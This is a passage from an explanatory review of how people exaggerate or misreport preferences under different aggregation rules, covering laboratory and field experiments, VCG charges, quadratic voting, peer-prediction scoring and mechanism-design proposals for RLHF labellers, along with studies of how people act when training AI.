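Practice made people less honest under the mean rule. In Karlsruhe, when students knew only their own ideal points, the share of honest proposals fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth, while the share of equilibrium proposals rose. Students could improve without knowing everyone's preferences, because they could work out a good reply from the last outcome and their own last proposal. In later rounds, 47% of proposals were the best reply to the others' previous proposals.

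In the first five rounds of the Milan experiment, students practised without learning the outcomes, and their behaviour barely changed. About a quarter of the reports that could be classified were at the predicted end. The researchers then began to announce the average after each round and let students keep the same ideal point for five rounds. In the sessions where students didn't know how ideal points were spread, the share of predicted reports rose from 30% in the first two rounds of this phase to 51% in the last two.

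Some of this improvement disappeared when students in those same sessions received new ideal points at the start of the next phase, but the share then rose again to 60%. De Sinopoli and colleagues conclude that many students had learned what worked in one position but not the general principle. In sessions where students knew how ideal points were spread, the drop was not statistically significant. Students who had taken a course in game theory exaggerated more often than the rest.

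Experience did not make people more honest under the median rule. The share of honest reports stayed between about 17% and 23% in every phase in Milan, and it declined in Karlsruhe. A student who exaggerates usually gets the same outcome as if she had been honest, so nothing shows her that honesty would be better.

How often people misreport optimally also depends on how hard the best report is to find. In one Karlsruhe group, all five students wanted the third project to get the most money, but in different amounts. One of them wanted to divide the budget 30, 15 and 55. Because three others proposed giving everything to the third project, her equilibrium proposal was to give all 100 to the first and nothing to the project she liked best. With this set of ideal points, only 11% of proposals under the mean rule matched the equilibrium, although 28% were best replies to the previous round.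 This problem hardly arises on a single scale, because there are only two extremes to choose from.

### A vote on real projects

Puppe and Rollmann also tested the rules outside the laboratory, in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations. A Field Experiment* (2022). They invited 510 students by email to help decide how to divide donations between a bicycle workshop and a campus garden. The students were in groups of 17, and each group controlled €100. Half of the groups used the mean rule and half used the median, and voters were not paid. The researchers expected more people to vote under the mean rule, because every vote changes a mean a little. Turnout was 29% under the mean rule and 26% under the median, but the difference was not statistically significant.

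The experiment found little sign of exaggeration. In a questionnaire after the vote, only 5 of the 74 voters under the mean rule and 6 of the 66 under the median rule said they had misreported. One of the five under the mean rule wanted the workshop to get €85, expected it to get €51, and entered €100. Another thought an even split would be best for the community but gave the workshop €80 because he would probably never use the garden. It is unclear whether his true preference was the even split or €80.

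Self-reports are weak evidence, since people who misreport may not admit it. Puppe and Rollmann also point out that votes were no more spread out under the mean rule than under the median rule. But that comparison is less convincing because laboratory subjects are not reliably honest under the median rule.

A simpler check uses only the votes. If voters had exaggerated fully under the mean rule, almost all of them would have given everything to one project. Across both rules, only 28 of the 138 voters who stated their sex gave 99% or more to one project, and some of those 28 may have wanted that allocation. The prediction of full exaggeration therefore fails here even if every claim to have voted honestly was false.

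Inexperience alone can't account for the gap between the field and the laboratory, because four out of five proposals in the Karlsruhe laboratory were already dishonest in the first round. Unlike the laboratory participants, the students in the field voted on projects they could use, did not know what the others wanted, and earned nothing from the result. The experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered.

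### Overestimating one's influence

How much people exaggerate should also depend on how much influence they think they have. In the field experiment, voters rated their own impact in six categories, from no impact to decisive. Puppe and Rollmann compared these ratings with how much each vote actually changed the outcome. The average change was €4.48 under the mean rule and €7.90 under the median rule. By this measure, 81% of voters under the mean rule and 64% under the median rule overestimated their impact.

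These percentages depend on the researchers' cutoffs. They counted a change of up to €5 as "very low" and only a change of more than €20 as decisive. Some voters may also have been thinking of the effect their vote could have had, rather than the effect it did have. With five voters, one person can move the mean by as much as €20. Still, voters believed on average that about nine people in their group had voted, when the true number was between four and five. That mistake should have made them underestimate their impact.

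Breitmoser and Valasek (2023), in *Why Do Committees Work?*, found a similar error in committees of three that had to decide whether a hidden colour was red or blue. Each member received a private hint that was correct 60% of the time, sent the others a message about it, and then voted. In one version, everyone earned 40 points if the committee chose the right colour, and anyone who voted red earned another 10, whether or not red was right.

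Suppose the committee decides by majority and all three members truthfully say that their hint was blue. Blue is then correct with probability 0.6³/(0.6³ + 0.4³), or about 77%. If a member knew her vote would be decisive, she would gain about 22 points on average by voting blue. But if the other two will vote blue anyway, she can vote red and collect the extra 10 points without changing the decision. She should therefore vote blue only if she thinks her vote has a greater than 10/22, or about 46%, chance of being decisive.

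In fact, members tended to send truthful messages, expected the others to do so, and voted with the majority of the messages. Committees made better decisions than the theory predicts. Breitmoser and Valasek conclude that members greatly overestimated their chance of being decisive. A dislike of lying could explain the honest messages but not the votes, since voting red for the bonus involves no lie. The researchers favour the explanation that people overreact to new information and so attach too much importance to their own messages and votes. Standard theory with random errors accounted for about 40% of the observed behaviour, and adding overreaction raised this to 87%.

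In these committees, overestimating their influence made people behave better, because everyone gained from a correct decision. Even where people want different outcomes, this error does not always lead to exaggeration. Most voters in the Karlsruhe field experiment overestimated their influence and still said they had voted honestly.

### From groups of 5 or 21 to a survey of thousands

In these experiments, many people recognised which way to exaggerate to move an average in their favour, and did so for very little money. In Milan, a student who exaggerated by 6 points moved the outcome by 6/21 = 0.29 points, worth about 4 cents. Her expected gain was less than 1 cent, because she had a one in five chance of being paid for that round. In Cyprus, exaggerating by 30 points out of 100 was worth about the same.

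With 10,000 participants and the same payments, the Milan student's expected gain would be about 0.002 cents. None of these three laboratory experiments varied the size of the group, so they can't show whether people would still exaggerate for so small a gain. The thousands of recorded choices are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent choices would be, because students in the same group respond to one another. Puppe and Rollmann had 12 independent groups for each rule, and Louis and colleagues ran three sessions for each.

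A dislike of lying may also be one of the main reasons survey respondents answer honestly, and it probably has less effect in the laboratory. A student who is assigned the number 6 and chooses 0 has not lied about herself, whereas a respondent who wants a caution level of 0.7 and reports 1 has. Any pleasure in taking a strong stand probably has less effect in the laboratory too. Voters in the field experiment had real preferences and admitted to very little misreporting. They thought only about nine people in their group had voted, so their honesty was not due to a belief that one vote among many would hardly matter.

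If exaggeration is incomplete, the mean report carries more information than the theory predicts. Under full exaggeration, the low-caution and high-caution populations, with true means of 0.39 and 0.82, both produce an outcome of 0.60. With the weights from Cyprus, 77% on the equilibrium outcome and 23% on the honest one, the outcomes would be about 0.55 and 0.65. A developer who knew those weights could tell the two populations apart. But the weights come from groups of five students who could watch one another's reports change, and survey respondents may behave more like the voters in the field experiment. If they all reported honestly, an outcome of 0.55 would mean a true mean of 0.55 rather than 0.39.

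## Payments and voting costs that encourage honest answers

Under the mean rule, a respondent can exaggerate without penalty. The median rule removes her gain from exaggerating but does not account for how strongly people feel. A third option, from economics, is to attach a price or reward to each answer so that an untrue answer costs the respondent more than it gains her.

### How much money is at stake

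For example, a respondent might have an ideal point of 0.8 in a survey whose outcome would be 0.6 if she were honest. Her loss grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and her ideal, and missing her ideal by the full length of the scale would be as bad for her as losing $1,000. Reporting 1 instead of 0.8 is then worth about 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × $1,000/n = $80/n to her, by the earlier formula for the 1/n gain. That is 80 cents in a survey of 100 and 0.8 cents in a survey of 10,000. If all n respondents stood to gain this much, it would take about $80 in total to offset their gains, regardless of n. If her loss grew in proportion to the distance instead, the total would be $200.

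Either sum is small compared with what surveys already cost. Kirk and colleagues' participants, for example, earned about £15,750 in total. But the estimate depends on respondents knowing how little influence they have. If each of 10,000 people believes she has 1% of the influence, each expects to gain 80 cents by exaggerating, and offsetting that for all of them would cost $8,000.

Each respondent's payment has to depend on her report, because she could take a flat 0.8 cents and still report 1. The developer also has to set the payment without knowing her ideal point.

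### Charging for harm to others

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a way around this in work published between 1961 and 1973. In a *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) scheme, the developer chooses the outcome that minimises the respondents' total reported loss. Each respondent then pays the amount by which her participation increased everyone else's losses.

For example, three people have ideal points of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, and each loses $1,000 times the squared distance between the outcome and her ideal. The outcome is the mean report, which minimises the total loss. Without the person at 0.3, the outcome would be 0.6 and the other two would lose nothing. When she reports 0.3, the outcome is 0.5 and the other two lose $10 each, so she pays $20. The table shows what happens if she reports something else.

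| Her report | Outcome | Her loss from the outcome | Her charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | $10.00 | $80.00 | $90.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | $22.50 | $45.00 | $67.50 |
| 0.3 (honest) | 0.50 | $40.00 | $20.00 | $60.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | $62.50 | $5.00 | $67.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | $90.00 | $0.00 | $90.00 |

Reporting 0 still brings the outcome closer to what she wants, but the charge rises by $60 and her loss falls by only $30. The same calculation gives the other two a charge of $5 each.

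Honesty is best for her whatever the others report. Her charge equals the others' loss minus what they would have lost without her, which she cannot affect. Her own loss plus the charge is therefore smallest when the total loss of all three people is smallest. The developer's rule minimises that total if she reports her true ideal point.

In a large survey, the charge for a report of x is about $1,000 × (x − m)²/n, where m is the average of the other reports. The respondent at 0.8 pays $40/n if she is honest and $160/n if she reports 1. The extra $120/n is more than the $80/n she would gain by reporting 1. If ideal points have a standard deviation of 0.2, the developer collects about $40 from the whole survey. The developer can deduct the charges from a fee it pays respondents for participating, so that nobody has to pay to answer. The fee doesn't affect a respondent's incentives as long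 as it is the same whatever she reports.

The developer assumed that avoiding a full-scale miss is worth $1,000 to every respondent. If it is worth $2,000 to the respondent at 0.8, her best report in a large survey is 1, and if it is worth $500, her best report is 0.7. The distance of her report from the average is proportional to how much she cares. Unless the ends of the scale limit some reports, the outcome still minimises the total loss, because people who care more have more weight. But the reports no longer match the ideal points, so the developer's estimate of F is distorted.

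In a complete VCG scheme, each respondent reports her ideal point and how much money it would be worth to her to avoid an outcome that differs from it, and her best strategy is to report both honestly. To do so, she must know how much she would pay for a slightly more cautious chatbot, which few people have thought about.

### Charges for training a language model

Kleine Buening and colleagues note that several recent proposals extend VCG payments to RLHF. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider a company that trains one model for several groups of customers, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group submits a reward model and its number of members. The company looks for the language model that maximises the members' total reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

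Without charges, a group can nearly always gain by misreporting. For example, a group might value a frank reply at 1, a guarded one at 0.4 and a refusal at 0.1. If it reports 0 for the refusal, the trained model refuses less often and more often gives the replies the group prefers. Sun and colleagues prove that this kind of misreporting helps a group whatever the other groups report, as long as the group places some value on every reply and doesn't value them all equally.

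The company then charges each group for the harm it does to the others, so each group does best by honestly reporting both its preferences and its size. For the penalties that developers commonly use, any other charge that always makes honesty optimal can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If the company measures the groups' rewards with an error of at most ε, a group of w members can gain no more than 2wε by misreporting its preferences.

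The main obstacle is computation. To calculate how much a group has harmed the others, the company needs the model it would have trained without that group, so n groups require n extra training runs. That may be feasible for five hospitals but hardly for 10,000 survey respondents. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company could use versions of the model saved during the main training run, which requires no extra training but no longer guarantees honesty, or it could cut each extra run short, which preserves the guarantee but can produce negative charges.

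An experiment tested the charges on Llama 2 with two simulated groups, one wanting harmless replies and the other humorous ones. To save computation, it chose from a fixed set of blended models instead of retraining for every report. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or by claiming to dislike what the other group wanted, but in every case its charge rose by more than it gained. This confirms that the charges work as calculated, but the groups were reward models, so it doesn't show how people would respond to the charges.

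Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, apply the same principle to individual labellers, who state a probability for each of several answers instead of choosing one. Their example shows that having many labellers doesn't always limit one person's influence. One labeller gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, while all the others give A 0.2 and B 0.8. The aggregation rule takes the lowest probability given to each answer, here 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, and rescales them to add up to 1, so A gets 1/3. If the first labeller instead reports 13/15 for A and 2/15 for B, the lowest values become 0.2 and 2/15, and A gets the 0.6 she wanted, however many other labellers there are.

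Park and colleagues charge each labeller for how much further her report moves the result from the other labellers' opinions. They prove that, if all labellers measure their loss by the same kind of distance, this charge makes honesty always optimal and the result the best one for the labellers as a whole. They acknowledge that most RLHF projects have no such charge. They suggest that a government that regulates large models could collect it as a tax, or that an AI company could adjust what it pays each labeller.

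### Votes at a quadratic price

*Quadratic voting* also charges people for influence, but the developer doesn't need to estimate the harm to others. People choose between two options and may buy as many votes as they like for either one. Buying v votes costs v² dollars, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9.

The price rises in this way so that people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Suppose the options are a frank assistant and a guarded one, and each extra vote raises the chance that the buyer's side wins by 2 percentage points. A voter who would pay $100 for a frank assistant values each vote at $2, and a voter who would pay $300 for a guarded one values it at $6. Each keeps buying until the next fraction of a vote costs as much as it is worth. Since v votes cost v² dollars in total, the marginal cost is 2v dollars per vote, so the first voter buys one vote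 and the second buys three.

If there are 60 people like the first voter and 40 like the second, the guarded assistant wins by 120 votes to 60. It is also worth more in total, at $12,000 compared with $6,000 for the frank one, although a simple majority vote would have chosen the frank one. Other prices would not keep votes proportional to how much voters care. With a cost of v³, the marginal cost would be 3v², and the voter who cares three times as much would buy only 1.7 times as many votes.

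The argument assumes that everybody's vote has the same chance of affecting the result. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, show that this is not strictly true, but that quadratic voting still works in large populations. In their model, voters know their own values and the distribution from which other voters' values are drawn, and a very close vote produces an outcome between the two options instead of a clear winner. Their measure of inefficiency runs from 0, when the vote always picks the option with the greater total value, to 1, when it never does. In every equilibrium of the kind they study, expected inefficiency approaches 0 as the number of voters grows.

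Nearly all voters buy votes almost in proportion to their values. Exceptions can arise when one option has the greater average value. If its supporters bought too few votes, many opponents would each find it worthwhile to buy enough to win alone, but if supporters bought too many, the result would be certain and nobody would have reason to buy any. In equilibrium, supporters buy just enough to deter all but the most extreme opponents. Such an *extremist* buys enough votes to overturn the result alone, but the chance that the population contains one shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of voters.

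In that case an ordinary voter's purchase also shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With 10,000 voters and values of a few hundred dollars, she would pay far less than a cent for a tiny fraction of a vote. Real people probably would not make such a calculation, especially since most voters in Puppe and Rollmann's field experiment overestimated their influence.

### Surveys with a budget of credits

Survey researchers have replaced the money with credits that have no use outside the survey. In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) gave respondents 100 credits to spend on votes for or against ten American policy proposals, such as a higher minimum wage. They avoided real money partly because how much people would spend depends on their income. Of the registered voters they recruited, 1,048 used only the credits, 1,095 used an ordinary seven-point scale and 1,055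 used both.

Respondents with credits gave fewer extreme answers than those using the ordinary scale. They took about 30 seconds longer and revised their votes five times on average, compared with once on the ordinary scale. Completion rates were about the same. The fall in extreme answers is weak evidence of honesty, however, because the budget makes it unavoidable. Ten votes on one proposal use up all 100 credits, and a respondent who votes equally on all ten proposals can cast at most three votes on each.

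Comparing answers with behaviour is a better test. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, asked a representative sample of US citizens about ten policies, using credits for some and ordinary scales for others. Respondents could then act on their opinions, for example by donating to a group that campaigns for gun control or writing to a senator about the minimum wage. The ordinary scale distinguished fairly well between people who acted on their opinions and people who didn't. Adding a question about how important the issue was to them improved the scale, and credits gave the most consistent improvement. Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) likewise found that answers given with credits matched people's choices about donating part of a $35 prize better than answers on an ordinary scale. Larger credit budgets worked better than small ones.

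These results suggest that scarce credits make people think about what matters most to them. But the votes didn't decide a policy in any of these surveys, so the results don't show how people would vote if they could influence one. A strategic respondent would spend more where her votes were more likely to matter. If she cared twice as much about an assistant's caution as about its warmth, but thought a vote on warmth was three times as likely to be decisive, she would buy 1.5 times as many votes on warmth, and a developer would wrongly conclude that she cared more about warmth.

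Like choices between two replies, credits can't show who cares more overall, because everyone gets the same budget. Cavaillé and colleagues add that some respondents may find the format too demanding and answer with a rule of thumb. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) notes that nobody had yet rigorously compared the method with more established voting systems for making decisions.

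### Scores based on other people's answers

Other schemes pay a respondent based on how her answer relates to other people's answers. Economists designed these schemes for questions about private information that nobody can check, such as whether a respondent found a chatbot's reply harmful.

In *peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the developer treats each answer as a forecast of another person's answer. Suppose the developer knows that if a respondent finds the reply harmful, there is a 40% chance that another randomly chosen respondent does too, and that if she finds it harmless, the chance is 20%. An answer of "harmful" counts as a forecast of 40%, and "harmless" as a forecast of 20%. The respondent earns $1 minus the squared error of the forecast. If she finds the reply harmful, she earns 76 cents on average by saying so and 72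 cents by calling it harmless.

The developer rarely knows these probabilities. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, gets them from the respondents instead. Each one gives her own answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. She then receives two scores:

- The answer score is ln(x/y), where x is the share of people who gave her answer and y is the geometric average of everyone's predictions for it. It is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted.
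- The prediction score is x₁ ln(q₁/x₁) + x₂ ln(q₂/x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the actual shares for the two answers and q₁ and q₂ are her predictions. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

For example, suppose 40% of respondents call the reply harmful and correctly predict that 40% will. The other 60% call it harmless and predict that only 20% will call it harmful.

| | Respondents who say "harmful" | Respondents who say "harmless" |
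|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 40% | 60% |
| Average prediction for their answer | 26.4% | 71.3% |
| Answer score | ln(0.4/0.264) = 0.42 | ln(0.6/0.713) = −0.17 |
| Prediction score | 0 | −0.10 |
| Total | 0.42 | −0.28 |

Respondents can expect a good score for answering honestly because people treat their own reaction as evidence about others. Someone who finds the reply harmful gives a higher estimate of how many others find it harmful than someone with the opposite reaction would. She therefore expects "harmful" to be more common than the average prediction, which would earn her a good score. The argument requires a large sample, respondents who draw similar conclusions from similar evidence, and honesty from everyone else.

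Respondents may also lie to influence the result, and the score does not account for that motive. In a large survey, a modest payment may still be enough to keep a lone respondent honest. In the peer prediction example, she loses 4 cents by lying, which is more than the 0.8 cents that exaggeration was worth to the respondent at 0.8. But a faction can make lying pay more than honesty. If half of those who find the reply harmless call it harmful to get a more cautious assistant, and nobody's predictions change, the share saying "harmful" rises to 70%. The answer score for "harmful" becomes ln(0.7/0.264) = 0.98, while the score for "harmless" falls to −0.87.

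*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* makes the same distinction between pooling knowledge, where participants don't care which answer wins, and an election, where they do. It proposes a voting scheme that also asks people to predict one another's answers, but encourages honesty through the choice of winner instead of payments. Voters may be unsure which option suits them, as when members of a department have each judged a job candidate's ability in a separate interview. If the members know how many of their colleagues will support or oppose the candidate regardless of ability, honest answers form an equilibrium in which no group can gain by changing its answers together.

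That result depends on the undecided voters all wanting an able candidate. In *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, Deng, Tao and Wang (2024) study landlords and tenants who vote on a housing tax without knowing whether it will raise or lower rents. Each person has a hunch about the effect, but the groups want opposite outcomes, so the smaller group has reason to mislead the larger. Under mild assumptions, if the groups are too close in size, no scheme can reliably find the option that an informed majority would choose.

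### Influence as the reward

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, regard payments as impractical and instead reward accurate labellers with more influence over later rounds of training. In each round, a labeller states the probability that one reply is better than another. The developer averages these probabilities using the labellers' weights, trains the model and then learns from customers which reply was better. The developer then multiplies each labeller's weight by 1 − α × (her average squared error), where α sets the severity of the punishment.

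A labeller who thinks the first reply has a 70% chance of being better expects a squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she reports 0.7, and 0.3 × 1² = 0.3 if she reports 1. For five labellers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. If every round posed a similar question, she would end with about three times as much weight by reporting honestly as by always reporting 1. Hao and Duan prove that honesty maximises a labeller's expected weight and that, over many rounds, the weighted average becomes about as accurate as the best single labeller.

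The proof assumes that labellers want weight for its own sake. Under this assumption even the median rule fails, because a labeller who wants her own number chosen will report whatever she expects the median to be. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider it more realistic that labellers care about the model's final behaviour. Such a labeller might gain weight by reporting honestly and then use it to exaggerate, most safely in the last round, when she has no future weight to lose.

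Hao and Duan also assume that every comparison has a correct answer, which customers eventually reveal. That may be reasonable when the question is whether a summary is accurate, but on questions of value it would mean punishing minorities for disagreeing. Suppose 60% of customers prefer frank replies, and two labellers honestly report probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. Their expected squared errors are 0.24 and 0.40, so after 100 rounds the second labeller has about one seventh of the first's weight. The simulations don't test this problem, because they generated both the labellers' preferences and the correct answers at random.

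### Wealth, collusion and fake accounts

Schemes that use real money measure strength of preference by willingness to pay, which depends on wealth. Suppose two people feel equally strongly about the assistant, but giving up $100 bothers the richer one only as much as giving up $10 bothers the other. The richer person will buy ten times as many votes under quadratic voting. VCG charges have the same bias when people report their own valuations. Giving everyone an equal budget of credits avoids this bias, but then a person who exaggerates gives up nothing outside the survey.

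Both schemes are also vulnerable to groups that coordinate their reports. In the example with ideal points of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, each of the two people at 0.6 has a total cost of $15 when everyone is honest, $10 from the outcome and $5 in charges. If they agree to report 0.7 instead, the outcome rises to 0.57 and each one's total cost falls to $10. Each person's exaggeration makes the other's report look less harmful, so the charges don't rise enough to deter them. The total cost to the person at 0.3 rises from $60 to about $107.

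With quadratic voting, a group can save money by splitting its votes among its members. Ten votes cost one person $100, but ten people who buy one vote each pay only $10 between them. Someone who wants ten votes could therefore pay nine others to vote as she wishes, or open nine more accounts. With 100 accounts, she could buy a tenth of a vote on each for a total of $1. A developer who sells influence at a rising price therefore has to verify that every account belongs to a different person. Verification is difficult in an anonymous online survey and may put off some of the people whose views the developer wants.

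## Evidence of misreporting in surveys and AI feedback

Outside the laboratory, researchers don't assign respondents their ideal points, so they can't tell from a report of 1 alone whether someone is exaggerating. They have to look for strategic misreporting indirectly, by checking whether answers change when the reason to misreport changes.

### Telling strategy from error

A researcher could tell a random half of the respondents that their answers will affect an AI system, and the other half that the answers are only for research. Random assignment makes the two groups' ideal points alike on average. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 30% of the first group report 1 compared with 20% of the second. The standard error of that 10-point gap is about 2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Exaggeration could explain the gap, but people may also think harder about a question that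 matters, or guess from the announcement what the researcher hopes to find.

Changing the aggregation rule helps separate these explanations. If one group's answers are combined by the mean rule and the other's by the median rule, both groups know their answers count, but only the first can gain by exaggerating. Puppe and Rollmann's vote on donations showed no difference between the rules. However, comparing the rules can miss some exaggeration because people also misreport under the median rule.

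Repeating a question measures random error, such as carelessness or indecision, but does not detect someone who exaggerates consistently.

Researchers can also compare what people say they prefer with what they choose when the choice requires them to give something up. Economists call the answers *stated preferences*, and the preferences inferred from actual choices *revealed preferences*. The two often differ. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) points out that the preferences people showed in PRISM's conversations differed from those they had stated in its earlier survey. Such a gap means at least one of the two measures is a poor guide to what people want, but it doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead.

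### Surveys with consequences

Economists have argued about such gaps for decades, because governments use surveys to value things that nobody buys. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, for example, economists used a survey to put a dollar value on the lost wildlife, according to the University of Stirling post. Critics object that people can name any figure if they will never have to pay it.

Theodore Groves, whose earlier work underlies the VCG scheme, and Richard Carson responded in 2007 with a theory of consequential surveys. In their account, a survey is consequential for a respondent if she cares about the outcome and believes her answer might affect it. If either condition fails, every answer is equally good for her, and economic theory can't predict what she will say. If both hold, she will give whatever answer serves her best, which may not be the honest one.

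For some questions, respondents do best by answering honestly. Suppose a government asks whether it should protect a wetland at a cost of $50 in tax per household, and a yes raises the chance that it will do so by a small amount d. By saying yes, a respondent who values the wetland at $80 gains d × $30 on average, while one who values it at $20 loses d × $30. Both therefore do best by answering honestly as long as d is not zero, even if it is one in a million.

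The argument requires that the government can collect the tax, that respondents believe the stated price, and that the answer affects nothing else. If the survey asks about a voluntary donation instead, a respondent can say yes to get the project started and then let others pay. If it asks for the most she would pay, she can name an extreme figure, as she can on a slider under the mean rule. If there are three options, she may abandon her favourite for one with a better chance of winning.

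Respondents can have a reason to misreport which of two chatbot replies they prefer, even though the question has only two answers, because a reward model applies what it learns from one comparison to many other replies. For example, a respondent who thinks a frank reply to a nurse is slightly better than a guarded one, but fears that the model will become too frank about weapons, has a reason to choose the guarded one.

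Carson, Groves and John List tested the theory in a field experiment published in 2014. People voted on whether everybody in their group should pay for a good, and the researchers varied the chance that the vote would be binding. Whenever that chance was above zero, people voted much as they did in a binding vote, but they voted differently when the vote was purely hypothetical. Christian Vossler, Maurice Doyon and Daniel Rondeau had reported similar evidence in 2012 from choices about a tree-planting project. People revealed their preferences truthfully if they thought they had more than a weak chance of influencing policy. The 2012 result is less conclusive, because people who believe that a survey matters may differ in other ways from those who don't.

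Both experiments used questions for which honesty is the best strategy. They suggest that people answer such questions more accurately when they believe their answers will have consequences, but they don't show how people answer when honesty isn't the best strategy.

### Answers that set a price or a playlist

People change their survey answers when an algorithm will use them to set a price. Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, sold Americans a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning £5. They first paid one group a fixed amount to answer surveys and say what they would pay for the ticket, and used the data to build a statistical model. They then told new participants that the model would use their survey answers to set their individual prices, which gave them a reason to look like people who would pay little.

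Some of the new participants answered ten questions about financial risk, and the others rated ten genres of film. Their answers differed from the first group's on seven of the risk questions but only two of the film questions. Only the participants who answered about risk got lower prices. People can fairly easily guess that a cautious investor would pay less for a lottery ticket, but what a fondness for horror films implies is much harder to guess.

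Bó and colleagues counted a question as different if the average, the spread or the overall distribution of answers changed significantly. With three independent tests on each of ten questions, the usual 5% threshold would flag one or two questions by chance, so the film results are little evidence of misreporting. The seven risk questions and the lower prices are much harder to attribute to chance.

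*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised test in which 750 people used a music player built by the researchers. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and the others heard only that the researchers were studying musical taste. After a warm-up session, the researchers gave each person one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. People told that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people told that it relied mainly on listening time.

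Much of this may be honest, since a person who presses "like" more often because the algorithm uses likes may be making her taste clearer. However, nearly half the participants said they adjust their behaviour to influence the platforms they normally use, and some said they ignore content they enjoy to avoid getting too much of it. That is strategic misreporting, although the evidence is self-reported.

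In both experiments, a person's answers determined her own price or playlist, whereas someone who answers an alignment survey has only a small influence on an outcome she shares with everyone else.

### Teaching an AI to be fair

The experiments closest to AI feedback use the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest. If she rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Responders would earn more by accepting any offer above zero, but they often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

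In Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), participants from Prolific played 24 rounds as the responder. In each round, the proposer split $10 and offered them between $1 and $6. Half the offers came from an AI and half from other people, but the source made no detectable difference to participants' answers. In the first experiment, 110 participants learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this in each round. Another 103 heard nothing about training. Everyone received 5% of their earnings from one randomly drawn round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 0.6 cents on average.

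The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the offers between $1 and $3. The difference was about 0.36 standard deviations (calculated from the published test results) and would arise by chance about once in 100 such experiments. The groups did not detectably differ on offers of $4 or more.

These participants might have wanted a generous opponent for their next session, so Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 339 recruits, in which some people trained an AI that only others would face. Those people rejected unfair offers about as often as people who were training their own future opponent. Both groups differed by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations from a comparison group that was not training an AI.

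The team's later paper, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), reports five experiments with the same general result. People who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers in a later session, even after the researchers told them their choices would no longer train anything. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that this session took place two or three days later. It adds that the effect remained when the researchers removed the webcam icon, which makes it less likely that people were merely reacting to feeling watched.

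These results show that people act differently when they know an AI will learn from them, but they may be trying to teach the AI rather than misreporting their preferences. A rejection isn't a statement about oneself that could be false. Someone might accept $3 in an ordinary game because she wants the money, yet think an AI should offer $5. If she rejects $3 while training the AI, her choice honestly reflects what she thinks it should offer, rather than what she would otherwise accept. Treiman gives the example of people who drive more carefully than usual because a self-driving car will learn from them. Their data would mislead a developer who wanted to know how people drive, but perhaps not one who wanted to know how they think a car should drive.

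The rejections also show little sign of exaggeration. If the AI learned to make offers that people accept, a participant trying to get the most money from it would have rejected $5 as well, to make it offer $6. In the second experiment, the training groups rejected more $4 offers than the comparison group, but there was no visible difference at $5 or $6. This is only suggestive, because Treiman and colleagues didn't tell participants how the AI would learn.

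*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reversed the AI's role, so that it learned to respond to offers. Some participants would later make offers to the AI themselves. They could earn more by accepting low offers, because they would get the money at once and later face an AI that accepted low offers too. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers conclude that people rely more on intuition than calculation when they train an AI. Kool had similarly said in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) that people might not have been thinking about future consequences at all, and noted that the team had not asked them about their motives.

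### Errors without strategy

People can also misinform an AI system even when accuracy is in their interest. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), participants chose between two lotteries 13 times and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. Afterwards they made 13 similar choices themselves. The AI's choices could determine their bonuses, so misleading it would only have hurt them.

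The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 predict each participant's later choices from either her first 13 choices or her written instructions. Across 267 people, it was right 74% of the time with the choices and 71% with the instructions. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to less than half a question in 13. Just two of a participant's past choices were as useful for prediction as her full instructions.

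When an AI wrote the instructions instead, they worked about as well as the choices, so words can describe such preferences. When people had to decide whether the AI should rely on their choices or their own instructions, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

The test somewhat favours past choices, because it scores both methods on how well they predict more choices of the same kind. For a question such as how an assistant should answer a nurse, there may be no comparable later choice. Written instructions also worked better for about a quarter of participants, so a developer who collected only choices would serve those people less well.

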